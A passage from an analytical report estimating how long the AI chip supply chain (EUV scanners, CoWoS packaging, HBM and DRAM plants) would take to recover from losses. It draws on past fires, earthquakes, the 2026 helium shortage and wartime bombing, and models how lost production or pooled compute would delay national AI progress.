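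Money would probably not be the main obstacle. ASML ended 2025 with €13.3 billion in cash and had spent only €1.6 billion that year on property, buildings and equipment, a third of what it spent on research and development. Customers and governments would have strong reasons to cover any shortfall, but beyond a certain point more money does little to speed up training optical engineers or polishing mirrors.

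### Adding packaging lines

TSMC's expansion of CoWoS is the best evidence of how fast capacity at one of these bottlenecks can grow. CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, and in 2025 alone it rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000, according to the analysts' estimates that Epoch AI uses. If all of ASML's plans succeed, it would multiply its output of standard scanners by two and a half in three years.

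The same numbers give a simple estimate of replacement time. If TSMC had lost half its CoWoS capacity of about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, it would have been left with roughly what it had a year earlier. Rebuilding at the 2025 pace would therefore have taken about a year. Losing four-fifths would have returned it to its level of late 2023, two years earlier. Because the capacity estimates are ranges, TSMC could have added as little as 25,000 or as much as 40,000 wafers a month of capacity over the course of 2025. At those rates, replacing 35,000 would take between 10 and 17 months.

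The output lost along the way is smaller than the replacement time suggests, since capacity returns gradually. If 35,000 wafers a month came back at a steady rate over a year, the average shortfall would be half that:

17,500 wafers × 12 months = 210,000 wafers

This equals three months of TSMC's full production at the end of 2025, or about a third of the CoWoS supply used in that year's chips. If TSMC had to wait six months for equipment before starting the first replacement line, it would lose another 210,000.

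Replacing lost capacity also delays growth, because the new lines would otherwise have added to the total. In a year when TSMC could have grown from 70,000 wafers a month to about 100,000, it would only have got back to 70,000. It would stay about a year behind its earlier path until it built faster than it had planned. The same applies to scanners and memory, and the delay matters most in an industry that is growing quickly.

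These figures all rest on outside estimates, and they leave out the time between the decision to expand and the first new line. When the generative AI boom began, TSMC had strong commercial reasons to hurry and still took about two years to catch up with demand for its CoWoS packaging. Demand kept rising during that time, so a company that only had to restore a fixed level of capacity would have finished sooner. Even so, a shortage that long makes it unlikely that packaging could recover from a large loss in a few months.

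The forecast that the CoWoS shortfall would halve during 2026 implies that capacity kept growing faster than demand. The record doesn't show how TSMC would rebuild from nothing, because throughout the expansion it had working lines on which to train staff and test new equipment. A company that had lost all its lines would have nowhere to do either, and would probably need at least two years to rebuild. Outside packaging companies could cover part of the gap in the meantime.

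### Memory plants and stacking lines

HBM depends on DRAM plants and stacking lines, which take different amounts of time to replace. A DRAM plant has the same sort of clean rooms and many of the same machines as a processor factory, while a stacking line does work closer to packaging.

Memory companies' announcements indicate roughly how long a DRAM plant takes. SK Hynix decided in April 2024 to build one to meet demand for AI memory, and planned to finish construction in November 2025. It opened the clean room slightly early and began installing machines, with volume production to follow in 2026. That is about two years from the start of work to volume output, but SK Hynix had a head start because it had begun the same project in 2022 and paused it when the memory market collapsed.

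Other plants have taken longer. Micron broke ground on a large American DRAM plant in September 2022, and at the end of 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027, nearly five years after construction began. Samsung restarted work in November 2025 on a plant that it had also put on hold, and aimed to have it running in 2028. Each of these companies set its pace partly by the price of memory. Micron had little reason to hurry in 2023, when DRAM makers were losing money, so its schedule reflects the market more than how fast a plant can be built.

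A new plant also takes time to go from its first wafer to full production. Fouquet told investors that memory makers were planning several very large plants that would open in phases over the coming years. A company fits out one part of the building, starts production there and adds machines to the next part as they arrive. If a plant were lost, the first phase of its replacement might restore some output within two or three years, and the last phase only much later.

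DRAM makers compete with TSMC for scanners. At the end of 2025, DRAM makers accounted for €15.5 billion of ASML's €38.8 billion in outstanding orders, heise online reports, and in the second quarter of 2026 they bought almost half of its new systems by value. SK Hynix's order for about 30 EUV scanners equals nearly half of ASML's expected output for 2026. Replacing a plant with that many scanners could take a large part of ASML's production for a year.

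However, DRAM depends on EUV less than the most advanced processors do. Fouquet said memory makers were buying more EUV scanners because a single EUV exposure costs less than several exposures on older machines. A company that could not get EUV scanners soon enough could therefore go back to the older method for at least some layers, but its costs would rise and each line would produce fewer wafers. Immersion scanners, the best of the older machines, are also in heavy demand. ASML expects to ship about 130 of them in 2026, twice as many as its EUV machines, and plans 30 percent more for 2027.

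A stacking line is faster to build. Micron broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in January 2025, planned to start operations in 2026 and expected the plant to add meaningfully to its output from 2027. That suggests the first lines take one to two years and large volume takes somewhat longer. Epoch AI cites Micron estimates that HBM sales rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Higher prices account for some of the increase, but none of the plants described above had reached volume production by then, so memory makers must also have moved existing DRAM lines to HBM and added stacking equipment.

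A memory maker that lost its stacking lines but kept its DRAM plant could hope to recover about as quickly as TSMC could replace packaging. If it lost the DRAM plant, building a new one would take several years, though converting ordinary DRAM lines to high-bandwidth memory would reduce the shortage for AI in the meantime.

Customers must also approve new HBM, which can add time. Samsung announced a 12-layer HBM3E in February 2024 but, according to press reports, won Nvidia's approval only in September 2025, about 19 months later. Samsung had to fix problems with the product itself, so this is closer to a bad case than a typical one. A company moving an already approved design to a new line would need less time, perhaps a few months. It could do some of this work while the line was still increasing its output, so approval may add less than its full length to the total.

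### Low and high estimates

The estimates below assume that rebuilding starts at once and that no further attack interrupts it. Those for production capacity cover the time from the start of rebuilding to volume output, or to volume output from the first phase in the case of a DRAM plant. For the two CoWoS entries, the low figures assume that TSMC could repeat its growth of 2024 and 2025, and the high figures add time to obtain equipment and train staff.

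| What has to be replaced | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An EUV scanner, clean-room build only | 15–16 weeks | 22 weeks | Data: ASML's target and its earlier build time |
| An EUV scanner, from order to delivery | just over 1 year | 3–4 years | Low: data. High: judgment, based on customers' interest in 2029 and 2030 |
| The ability to make EUV scanners | 3 years | 10 years | Judgment |
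| Half of CoWoS capacity | 1 year | 2 years | Low: data on past expansion. High: judgment |
| All CoWoS capacity | 2 years | 4 years | Judgment |
| HBM stacking lines | 1 year | 2–3 years | Low: data from one announced schedule. High: judgment |
| A DRAM plant | 2 years | 5 years | Data: announced schedules |
| Customer approval of HBM | a few months | 19 months | Low: judgment. High: data from one product |

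## What fires, earthquakes and shortages show about recovery

Accidents and natural disasters show how fast a damaged plant resumes production and what its customers do in the meantime. This can't be learned from construction schedules, which cover adding capacity under normal conditions. Fires and earthquakes have hit memory plants, a chemical supplier, ASML and TSMC. In 2026 a war also cut off about 30 percent of the world's supply of helium, which is essential to chipmaking.

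### Fires at single plants

On July 4, 1993, an explosion stopped a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan that supplied 50 to 60 percent of the epoxy resin for chips' plastic housings. According to an August report in Tech Monitor, Sumitomo estimated that about 80 percent of all chips used this resin, and most buyers held only one or two months' stock. Memory prices for immediate delivery had already risen by at least 30 percent. Tech Monitor had earlier reported that distributors were quoting $65 to $72 for a module that had cost $33 the week before.

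The feared shortage never arrived. Other resin makers had been running well below capacity, and large chipmakers had resin in their warehouses. Small computer makers, which held few memory chips, were the most exposed to the price rise. Chipmakers received $112 in new orders for every $100 of shipments in July but only $100 by October, probably because some customers had ordered extra chips as a precaution. Sumitomo restarted the plant within five months, and the industry's trade association declared the danger over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*.

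A fire on September 4, 2013, damaged SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, which made almost a sixth of the world's DRAM, according to *China fire rattles world chip supply chain* (Wang, 2013). SK Hynix resumed some production after three days, but probably very little, since *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage* (Kuo, 2013) describes a month-long stoppage. The stoppage cut world DRAM supply by 10 percent that month. The plant could process 30,000 wafers in October and 70,000 in November. SK Hynix aimed for 100,000 in December and the usual 130,000 in January.

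Those figures allow an estimate of the total loss. If the plant produced nothing for the rest of September, the shortfalls from September to December add up to:

113,000 + 100,000 + 60,000 + 30,000 ≈ 300,000 wafers

This is about 2.3 months of normal production. Soon after the fire, DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research division, had estimated a loss of at least 260,000 wafers. Because wafers spend weeks in a plant, Kuo did not expect output to return to normal until early March, six months after the fire.

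DRAM prices rose by nearly 20 percent in under three months, although TrendForce had expected them to fall. Large customers booked nearly 30 percent of Micron's capacity for PC memory, DIGITIMES (2013) reported, leaving less for other buyers. Some PC makers turned to smaller Taiwanese suppliers. SK Hynix brought in machines from one of its Korean plants, switched Korean lines from flash storage to DRAM, and arranged for suppliers to install new equipment in three weeks instead of the usual four to six. Chai (2013) estimated that world DRAM capacity was 5.7 percent lower in the fourth quarter than in the third.

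Renesas, a Japanese company with about 30 percent of the world market for car microcontrollers, had less room to adapt when one of its lines caught fire in March 2021, during a chip shortage. Renesas said that it or outside manufacturers could in principle make about two-thirds of the line's products elsewhere, but they did not have enough free capacity to do so immediately. Customers and suppliers sent staff to help with repairs, and up to 1,600 people a day worked on them. Production restarted after four weeks and reached its old level after 14. Carmakers lost output in the meantime. Chip prices were already rising before the fire, so its effect on them is hard to isolate.

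ASML, the only seller of EUV scanners, had a fire in January 2022 at a site in Berlin that makes scanner parts. Within three weeks, the company said the fire would not significantly affect its output for the year, which left little reason for prices to change. But the fire affected less than 1 percent of the site's floor space, so the episode shows how well ASML could work around a local problem, which is much easier than replacing a factory.

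### Two earthquakes in Taiwan

The earthquake of April 3, 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, interrupted production at TSMC. The company reported that more than 70 percent of its chipmaking machines were working again within ten hours, and over 80 percent at its newest plants. Its EUV scanners were not damaged. TSMC scrapped some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. The earthquake cost the company about NT$3 billion after insurance, or roughly half a percent of that quarter's revenue.

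A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC more, about NT$5.3 billion, or 0.6 percent of quarterly revenue. The company's revenue was still within the range it had forecast days before the earthquake.

Memory prices moved more than these losses would suggest. Micron, which makes DRAM in Taiwan, expected the 2024 earthquake to reduce its supply for one quarter by at most a mid-single-digit percentage. Soon afterward, TrendForce raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in DRAM contract prices from 3–8 percent to 13–18 percent. Buyers also worried that HBM would crowd out ordinary memory, so the earthquake accounts for only part of the change.

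TSMC plans for earthquakes, and its plants suffered no structural damage in the 2024 earthquake. Its quick restart is good evidence about interruptions that leave a plant standing, but not about how long TSMC would need to recover if a plant were destroyed.

### The Gulf shock of 2026

Helium is a byproduct of natural gas processing. Chipmakers use it mainly to carry heat away from wafers, and no other affordable gas does this as well. Qatar produced about 30 percent of the world's supply before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Iranian strikes stopped production at Qatar's main gas complex on March 2, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked shipments.

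Early warnings about the helium shortage were severe. *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (RealClearWire, 2026) reported in April that spot prices had risen by 40 to 100 percent and that chipmakers could store only about six weeks' supply of liquid helium. An executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of chip-industry components, said in March that the shortage was already affecting production at VAT and other companies. Taiwan looked especially exposed. It bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

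Chip plants still kept running. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of the year. In June TSMC said it expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none, according to *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru).

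A rough calculation shows why chipmakers could bear a loss of this size. Fortune (2026) reported that world helium supply in 2025 was about 184 million cubic meters and demand about 170 million, so the market had a surplus before the war. Without Qatar's 30 percent, supply would fall to about 129 million cubic meters a year, 41 million short of demand. But chipmakers use only about a quarter of all helium, or roughly 42 million cubic meters. The remaining supply would be about three times that, so they could get enough if they outbid other users.

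Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, an analyst at the credit rating company Moody's, told Petroni and Orru that chipmakers' margins are high enough for them to outbid nearly all other buyers for helium. He also said that underground storage caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. By the figures above, that helium would cover the worldwide shortfall for about a year if the owners released it all.

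Recycling reduced the amount of helium that chipmakers had to buy. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, Hutcheson reports. A plant that raises its recovery rate from 80 to 90 percent halves its purchases, so its stocks last twice as long. Chipmakers had also learned from earlier shortages. According to Scientific American, they used to keep only days' worth of helium but began stockpiling after the pandemic. Samsung and SK Hynix started 2026 with enough to last at least until June, and paid extra for American supplies.

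By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). So Taiwan had replaced its main supplier in little more than four months. Meanwhile, Russia imposed export controls on helium in April, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). China temporarily banned helium exports in July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026).

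Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, raised its helium prices by more than 30 percent on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). By October spot prices had tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026). Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said one of its three helium suppliers was rationing deliveries. But a chemist interviewed in November for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company closing a plant.

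Korean memory makers showed no sign of a large loss of output by autumn. South Korea's chip exports reached a record $63 billion in November, 265 percent more than a year earlier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. But memory prices had risen so much that the value of exports can't show how many chips the companies shipped. Prices are a little more informative. A Korean report on the same data, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026), gives the contract price of a common DRAM chip as $45 in July and $51 in November. AI demand was already raising prices, so a sudden drop in output would probably have pushed this price up by more than 13 percent in four months.

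The evidence for Taiwanese logic chips is also indirect. TSMC raised its 3-nanometer capacity in the second quarter, while Qatar's helium was cut off, and its main problem in autumn was that customers wanted more wafers than it could make. The helium shortage might have slightly reduced TSMC's output, but not by enough to appear in its public statements.

The war also threatened Taiwan's electricity supply, because the island had bought about a third of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Qatar and had to look for replacements. Power plants burn the gas, so it could not be recycled as helium can. In June, TSMC said it expected no significant impact, which suggests that Taiwan had found enough fuel to keep the chip plants supplied with power.

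Data centers fared worse. Drone strikes on March 1 damaged Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon warned of a prolonged recovery, RealClearWire reports. The comparison between losing installed compute and losing new chips assumed that a country could house replacement chips immediately. If data centers take a long time to repair, losing them would do more harm than that comparison suggests.

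### Why Qatar's supply did not return

In Qatar, damage and blocked shipping had separate effects. The strikes removed only 17 percent of the country's LNG capacity, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* (2026). In June the undamaged facilities were ready to restart and could have reached full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). Qatar was preparing to resume shipments while American and Iranian officials negotiated.

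The Strait of Hormuz stayed closed, and in September Qatar told customers that LNG shipments would remain suspended into November and early December, according to The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026). Because of the closure, over 80 percent of the country's LNG capacity stood almost idle for months, although the strikes had not damaged it. A blockade of Taiwan could also idle undamaged chip plants, because they need foreign materials and have to export what they make.

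The damaged LNG units will take much longer. Qatar's energy minister said on December 5 that they would restart by mid-2029, ahead of schedule but more than three years after the attack (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*). The closure of the strait also kept out equipment for new LNG units that Qatar had hoped would replace some of the lost volume. A chipmaker rebuilding under a blockade would have the same problem getting its machines.

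### How early estimates compared with outcomes

Within days or weeks of a disruption, engineers and analysts often guessed how long recovery would take. The table compares some of these guesses with the actual recovery times.

| Disruption | Early estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo, 1993 | At least 6 months to restart | Restart within 5 months |
| SK Hynix, 2013 | 3–6 months to full operation | Full capacity expected after just over 4 months |
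| Renesas, 2021 | Full capacity in a little over 2 months | Full capacity after just over 3 months |
| Qatar's helium, 2026 | 4–6 months to normal supply, if the war ended at once | Exports still severely curtailed after nearly 8 months |

Only Sumitomo clearly beat the early estimate. SK Hynix was on course to recover within the expected range, and Renesas missed its own target by several weeks. The estimate for Qatar assumed peace, and it failed more because of the war than because of poor forecasting. Buyers' fears were less accurate than the repair estimates. In 1993 and 2026, buyers expected chip production to suffer, but it barely did, because they could get enough resin or helium elsewhere.

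That result depended on spare supply. Rival resin makers had unused capacity in 1993, and helium was in surplus before the war. Renesas's customers had no such alternative in 2021 and lost production. HBM, CoWoS and advanced logic were all scarce in 2026, so a loss in any of them would have effects more like those of the Renesas fire.

AI companies would also find it harder to make up a shortage by outbidding other users, because AI already takes about 90 percent of HBM. Chipmakers can take helium from many other industries, and a 30 percent loss of helium left more than enough for every chip plant. If HBM supply fell by 30 percent, AI companies would have 22 percent less than before even if they bought all that remained.

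Nearly all the help in these cases came from plants and companies that the disaster had not affected. SK Hynix had working plants in Korea, Renesas's customers could spare staff, and equipment makers could deliver new machines. A state trying to stop an industry would presumably disrupt more than one plant, and fighting might keep engineers and parts from reaching any of them. Governments may also hold back supplies from countries they are not fighting, as Russia and China have done by limiting helium exports.

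These cases therefore support the lower estimates of replacement time when the loss is limited and the company's other plants and suppliers still work. They are weak evidence about the loss of a whole industry. The 1993 explosion cut off the largest market share of any of these cases, but rivals already knew how to make the chemical involved, whereas only one company sells EUV scanners.

### German ball bearings

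The best-known wartime case is the Allied bombing of Germany's ball-bearing industry. In 1943 plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, and Allied planners thought war production could not continue without them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a postwar study of the bombing's effects, found that Schweinfurt's output had fallen to 35 percent of its earlier level in September 1943. Yet it found no evidence that the attacks measurably affected essential war production.

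German industry had large stocks of bearings, and its engineers redesigned equipment to use other types. The government moved production to more places and gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials. By autumn 1944 output had returned to its pre-raid level. The Allies had also given German industry time to adapt when heavy aircraft losses led them to suspend the attacks on Schweinfurt for four months. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later wrote that sustained attacks could have halted arms production.

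Attacks on fuel had a different result. The Survey found that German synthetic plants' output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September after repeated attacks, and the shortage grounded much of the air force. Aircraft burned fuel continuously, and engineers could not redesign them to fly without it.

Designers can put less high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on each chip, much as German engineers found ways to use fewer ball bearings. But HBM was so scarce in 2026 that most buyers could hardly have built up a reserve like the one that kept German industry running through the winter of 1943.

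## When lost production would begin to slow AI development

AI developers cut off from new accelerators would still have their installed compute and the accelerators already in production. The time before the loss of an industry slowed AI development would depend largely on how many steps in the supply chain separate that industry from the data center.

### Accelerators already on their way

TSMC makes logic dies about 16 weeks before accelerators ship and packages them about eight weeks before. Accelerators would therefore keep shipping for almost four months if logic production was lost, and for about two months if packaging was lost. Epoch AI calculates from these lags that the AI chips sold in 2025 used wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025.

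The lag for HBM is at least as long as the lag for packaging, and it could be longer because Nvidia and AMD keep stocks of parts. Epoch AI assumes that the parts they hold for AI chips are mainly HBM. If the memory plants stopped, TSMC could keep packaging chips until that HBM ran out, which would probably be soon given the shortage.

Epoch AI treats all of these lags as ranges. Shipments would end sooner if an accident ruined the chips on a packaging line than if it left them intact. If packaging alone stopped, logic dies and HBM would pile up, and a restored line could clear the backlog only as fast as its capacity allowed.

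Data center operators then have to install what they receive. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. But chip sellers may record a sale before the data center receives anything. Allowing for this, installed compute could keep growing for two to eight months after packaging stopped.

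### What a loss would do over three years

How much those months matter depends on how fast compute is growing. The computing power of new AI chips doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The total stock tripled in 2025, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. A later entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so 2.5 is a reasonable working figure.

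Suppose a country's installed compute stands at 1 on the day of the loss and would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. One industry stops completely and does not recover for three years, and nothing can take its place. Chips go into service as soon as they ship, and none wear out. The stock then freezes once the last accelerators in production arrive:

after a loss of packaging: 2.5^(8/52) ≈ 1.15

after a loss of logic: 2.5^(16/52) ≈ 1.33

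If scanner deliveries stopped, machines already delivered would keep raising output for about a year, since a new production line takes at least that long to start producing chips for sale. The example assumes that chip output grows as planned for a year and then stays level. By then the stock is 2.5, and it keeps growing by about 2.3 a year (2.5 × ln 2.5).

| What stops | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
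|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Packaging or HBM | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Logic | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Scanner deliveries | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

After one year without packaging, the country's compute is ten months behind its expected growth. A halt in scanner deliveries takes three years to cause the same delay.

If the stock of compute tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the planned stock would be 3, 9 and 27 times its starting level after one, two and three years. Losing packaging would still hold it at about 1.2 times that level, while losing scanner deliveries would leave it at 3, 6.3 and 9.6 times. Faster growth widens the gap between planned and actual stock but hardly changes when it begins.

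A partial loss would have a smaller effect. If half of packaging capacity survived and its output stayed level, the stock would reach about 1.6 after a year and 2.1 after two. Installation time would also reduce the effect at first, because hardware already shipped would still come into operation. If packaging were lost completely, the stock would stop growing at about 1.4 with a delay of one quarter between shipment and operation, and at about 1.8 with a delay of two quarters.

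The assumption that no chips wear out is reasonable until toward the end of the period in the table, when failures would begin to matter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its count because new chips arrive so fast that old ones hardly affect the total. That reason would no longer apply if deliveries stopped, but most of the stock would be fairly new at that point. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 84 percent of it is less than two years old (1 − 1/2.5²), and AI chips generally last several years.

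The scanner figures are the least certain. AI production uses only about a quarter of the world's scanners, so AI companies could in principle take over capacity that now serves phones and computers. Quadrupling AI output would sustain 2.5-fold annual growth for another year and a half, provided that HBM and packaging kept up. Better chip designs would also get more computing power out of each wafer. But output would fall instead of staying level if the same loss also cut off parts and service.

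Compute growth might also slow without any attack, and lost production would then matter less. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to build and that uncertain returns will make investors proceed in smaller steps. A country that lost packaging would have 71 percent of its planned compute after a year if planned growth were 1.5-fold a year, compared with 46 percent if it were 2.5-fold.

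### A model of the delay

AI progress depends on better software as well as compute, so the amount of compute lost does not by itself determine how much progress slows. A 2026 model designed to account for both estimates how long the loss of data centers or chip production would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence.

The model's goal is the amount of effective compute that forecasters think would produce either AI systems better than the best human AI researchers or superintelligence. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute on the same chips.

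The strike model takes its growth in the world's chips from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. In that forecast, the world's AI compute grows about tenfold by December 2027, a little more slowly than the current rate estimated by Epoch AI. In the strike model, China's share of the total falls from 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack because controls on imports, smuggling and remote access tighten. Software progress comes from a separate model by the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario. In it, algorithms improve through experiments and, increasingly, through the work of AI systems. The strike model then removes some of a country's compute and calculates how much later that country reaches the goal.

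Losing data centers had little effect, even when the country lost 90 percent of its compute, because compute was growing so quickly. Using the growth figures above, a country whose stock fell from 1 to 0.1 but which still received all its new chips would reach 2.5 about four months late and 10 only about one month late. Research missed in the meantime would add to the delay.

In the model, losing chip production caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The model assumes that without leading-edge logic and packaging, more than 90 percent of new compute would be missing for years. This assumption fits the longer replacement times for these industries better than the shorter ones.

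Production losses had less effect the closer the rival was to its goal. If the rival needs ten times its present compute, a freeze at 1.2 times stops it from getting there by hardware alone, but if it needs only 10 percent more, the accelerators already in production are enough. In the last year before superintelligence, no scenario delayed a country by more than three years. The model's author describes attacks on compute in general as a delay of roughly one to five years, and concludes that a government relying on them to hold off a rival indefinitely would be taking a very large risk.

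The calculation assumes that the attacked country keeps building at its original pace. Private investors might refuse to fund data centers that could be destroyed next, insurers might refuse to cover them, and it is unclear whether a government would pay instead. Even with funding, a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The effect of losing data centers could therefore last longer than calculated.

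The baseline also leaves out war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes AI forecasters for ignoring such shocks and notes that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts do not mention a conflict. A war that stopped chip production would probably also disrupt energy, trade and finance, so the missing chips would cause only part of the resulting delay.

### Pooling surviving compute

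A government that feared losing the race could take chips from other users and give them to its leading developer. In the model, the developer receives 90 percent of the country's surviving compute and of all compute built later, and uses all of it for research and development (R&D). Before the attack, it used 37 percent of its own compute to serve customers. This reallocation offset much of the delay, and after some production losses the developer had more compute for R&D than it would have had without the attack.

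Current figures make that result less strange than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the five best-equipped frontier developers at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
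| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

Together the five had about 6.1 million, which was between 38 and 51 percent of the world's operating AI compute, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI divided its share about evenly between R&D and serving users, so it had roughly 0.9 million for R&D. If the US government gave OpenAI 90 percent of the compute all five used, and it used all of that for R&D, it would have 5.5 million, more than six times as much. OpenAI's total compute has been quadrupling each year, and at that rate it would need about 16 months to grow by the same factor. These estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's figure, for instance, could be from 1 to 2.5 million.

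Some pooling would happen without a government order. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and they could outbid weaker AI companies and users of other kinds of AI for more. If the world's stock stopped growing, the two could keep quadrupling their compute each year for at most 14 to 16 months, and in practice for less time, because the other users include Google and Meta, which own their chips. A freeze would still probably slow frontier developers later than their smaller competitors.

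The model leaves out several drawbacks of pooling chips. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and a developer that stopped serving customers would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Anthropic alone uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and a company has to adapt its software to move work from one type to another. Chips scattered over many data centers are also hard to combine for training a single AI model, though they can run separate experiments.

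If production stopped, a government would gain little by spending more, while reassigning existing chips would help its chosen developer at once. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* notes that the original Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP at its peak. Worldwide spending on AI data centers and chips is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of US GDP.

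A country can pool its compute only once, and the gain shrinks as the leading developer's share grows. If that developer has 10 percent of the country's compute and uses half of it for R&D, giving it 90 percent of the total for R&D would multiply its R&D compute by 18. If it already has 20 percent, the gain would be ninefold. AI 2027 forecasts that the largest two or three developers will each have 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2027, up from 5 to 10 percent in early 2025.

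The model may also overstate how effective pooling is. It compares a country that was attacked and pooled its chips with one that was not attacked and did not pool them. But the fears that would lead a rival to attack, especially the fear that superintelligence is near, could lead the target country's government to pool its compute even without an attack. If it had already done so, an attack would set it back by the full amount, because it would have no unused reserve to offset the loss.

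### Whether software progress needs more chips

The three-year limit depends mainly on how the model treats software. If AI systems can keep improving algorithms on a fixed number of chips, and each improvement speeds up the next, a country can eventually reach superintelligence however few chips it has left. A freeze could hold the country back for much longer if progress in algorithms requires more and more chips for experiments.

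Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the case in which compute is the only limit. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

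dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. AI progress is therefore proportional to compute growth, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

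The formula can also show what a freeze would do. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. In their data, OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, or about 3.3-fold a year. Together these raise effective compute about 11.5-fold a year. Setting both λ and β to 1 roughly fits these rates, and a fixed number of chips then adds the same amount to A each year, so that growth slows in percentage terms. After three years of frozen compute:

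A = 1 + 3 × ln 3.5 ≈ 4.8

Without the freeze, effective compute would have grown that much in less than eight months, so the freeze delays that growth by about 28 months. Setting both exponents to one half shortens the delay only to 26 months. The table compares this with two cases in which the freeze does not slow software progress. Each delay is relative to a case with no freeze and the same pace of software progress.

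| Software progress during a three-year freeze | Gain in efficiency | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Limited by the chips available for experiments | about 5-fold | 28 months |
| Continues at 3.5-fold a year | 43-fold | 18 months |
| Twice as fast, because AI does much of the research | about 1,800-fold | 12 months |

The gap between the cases grows with time. If experiments are the only limit, ten years with a fixed stock of chips would produce roughly as much progress as one ordinary year does now. That is much closer to the lasting delay supporters of a production halt hope for than to a limit of three years.

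The evidence does not settle which case is right. Whitfill and colleagues tested their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. On a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute, a single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had trained the models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive. The test also covers only whether more training compute makes a better model, not whether developers need more compute to discover better algorithms, which is what matters after a loss of chips.

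Past growth doesn't resolve this either, because compute and the number of AI researchers have risen together, and either could explain the improvement in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues show that their conclusion holds when researchers are added to the formula, as long as researchers and compute grow at similar rates. A chip cutoff would break that pattern, because compute would stop growing while companies could still hire researchers.

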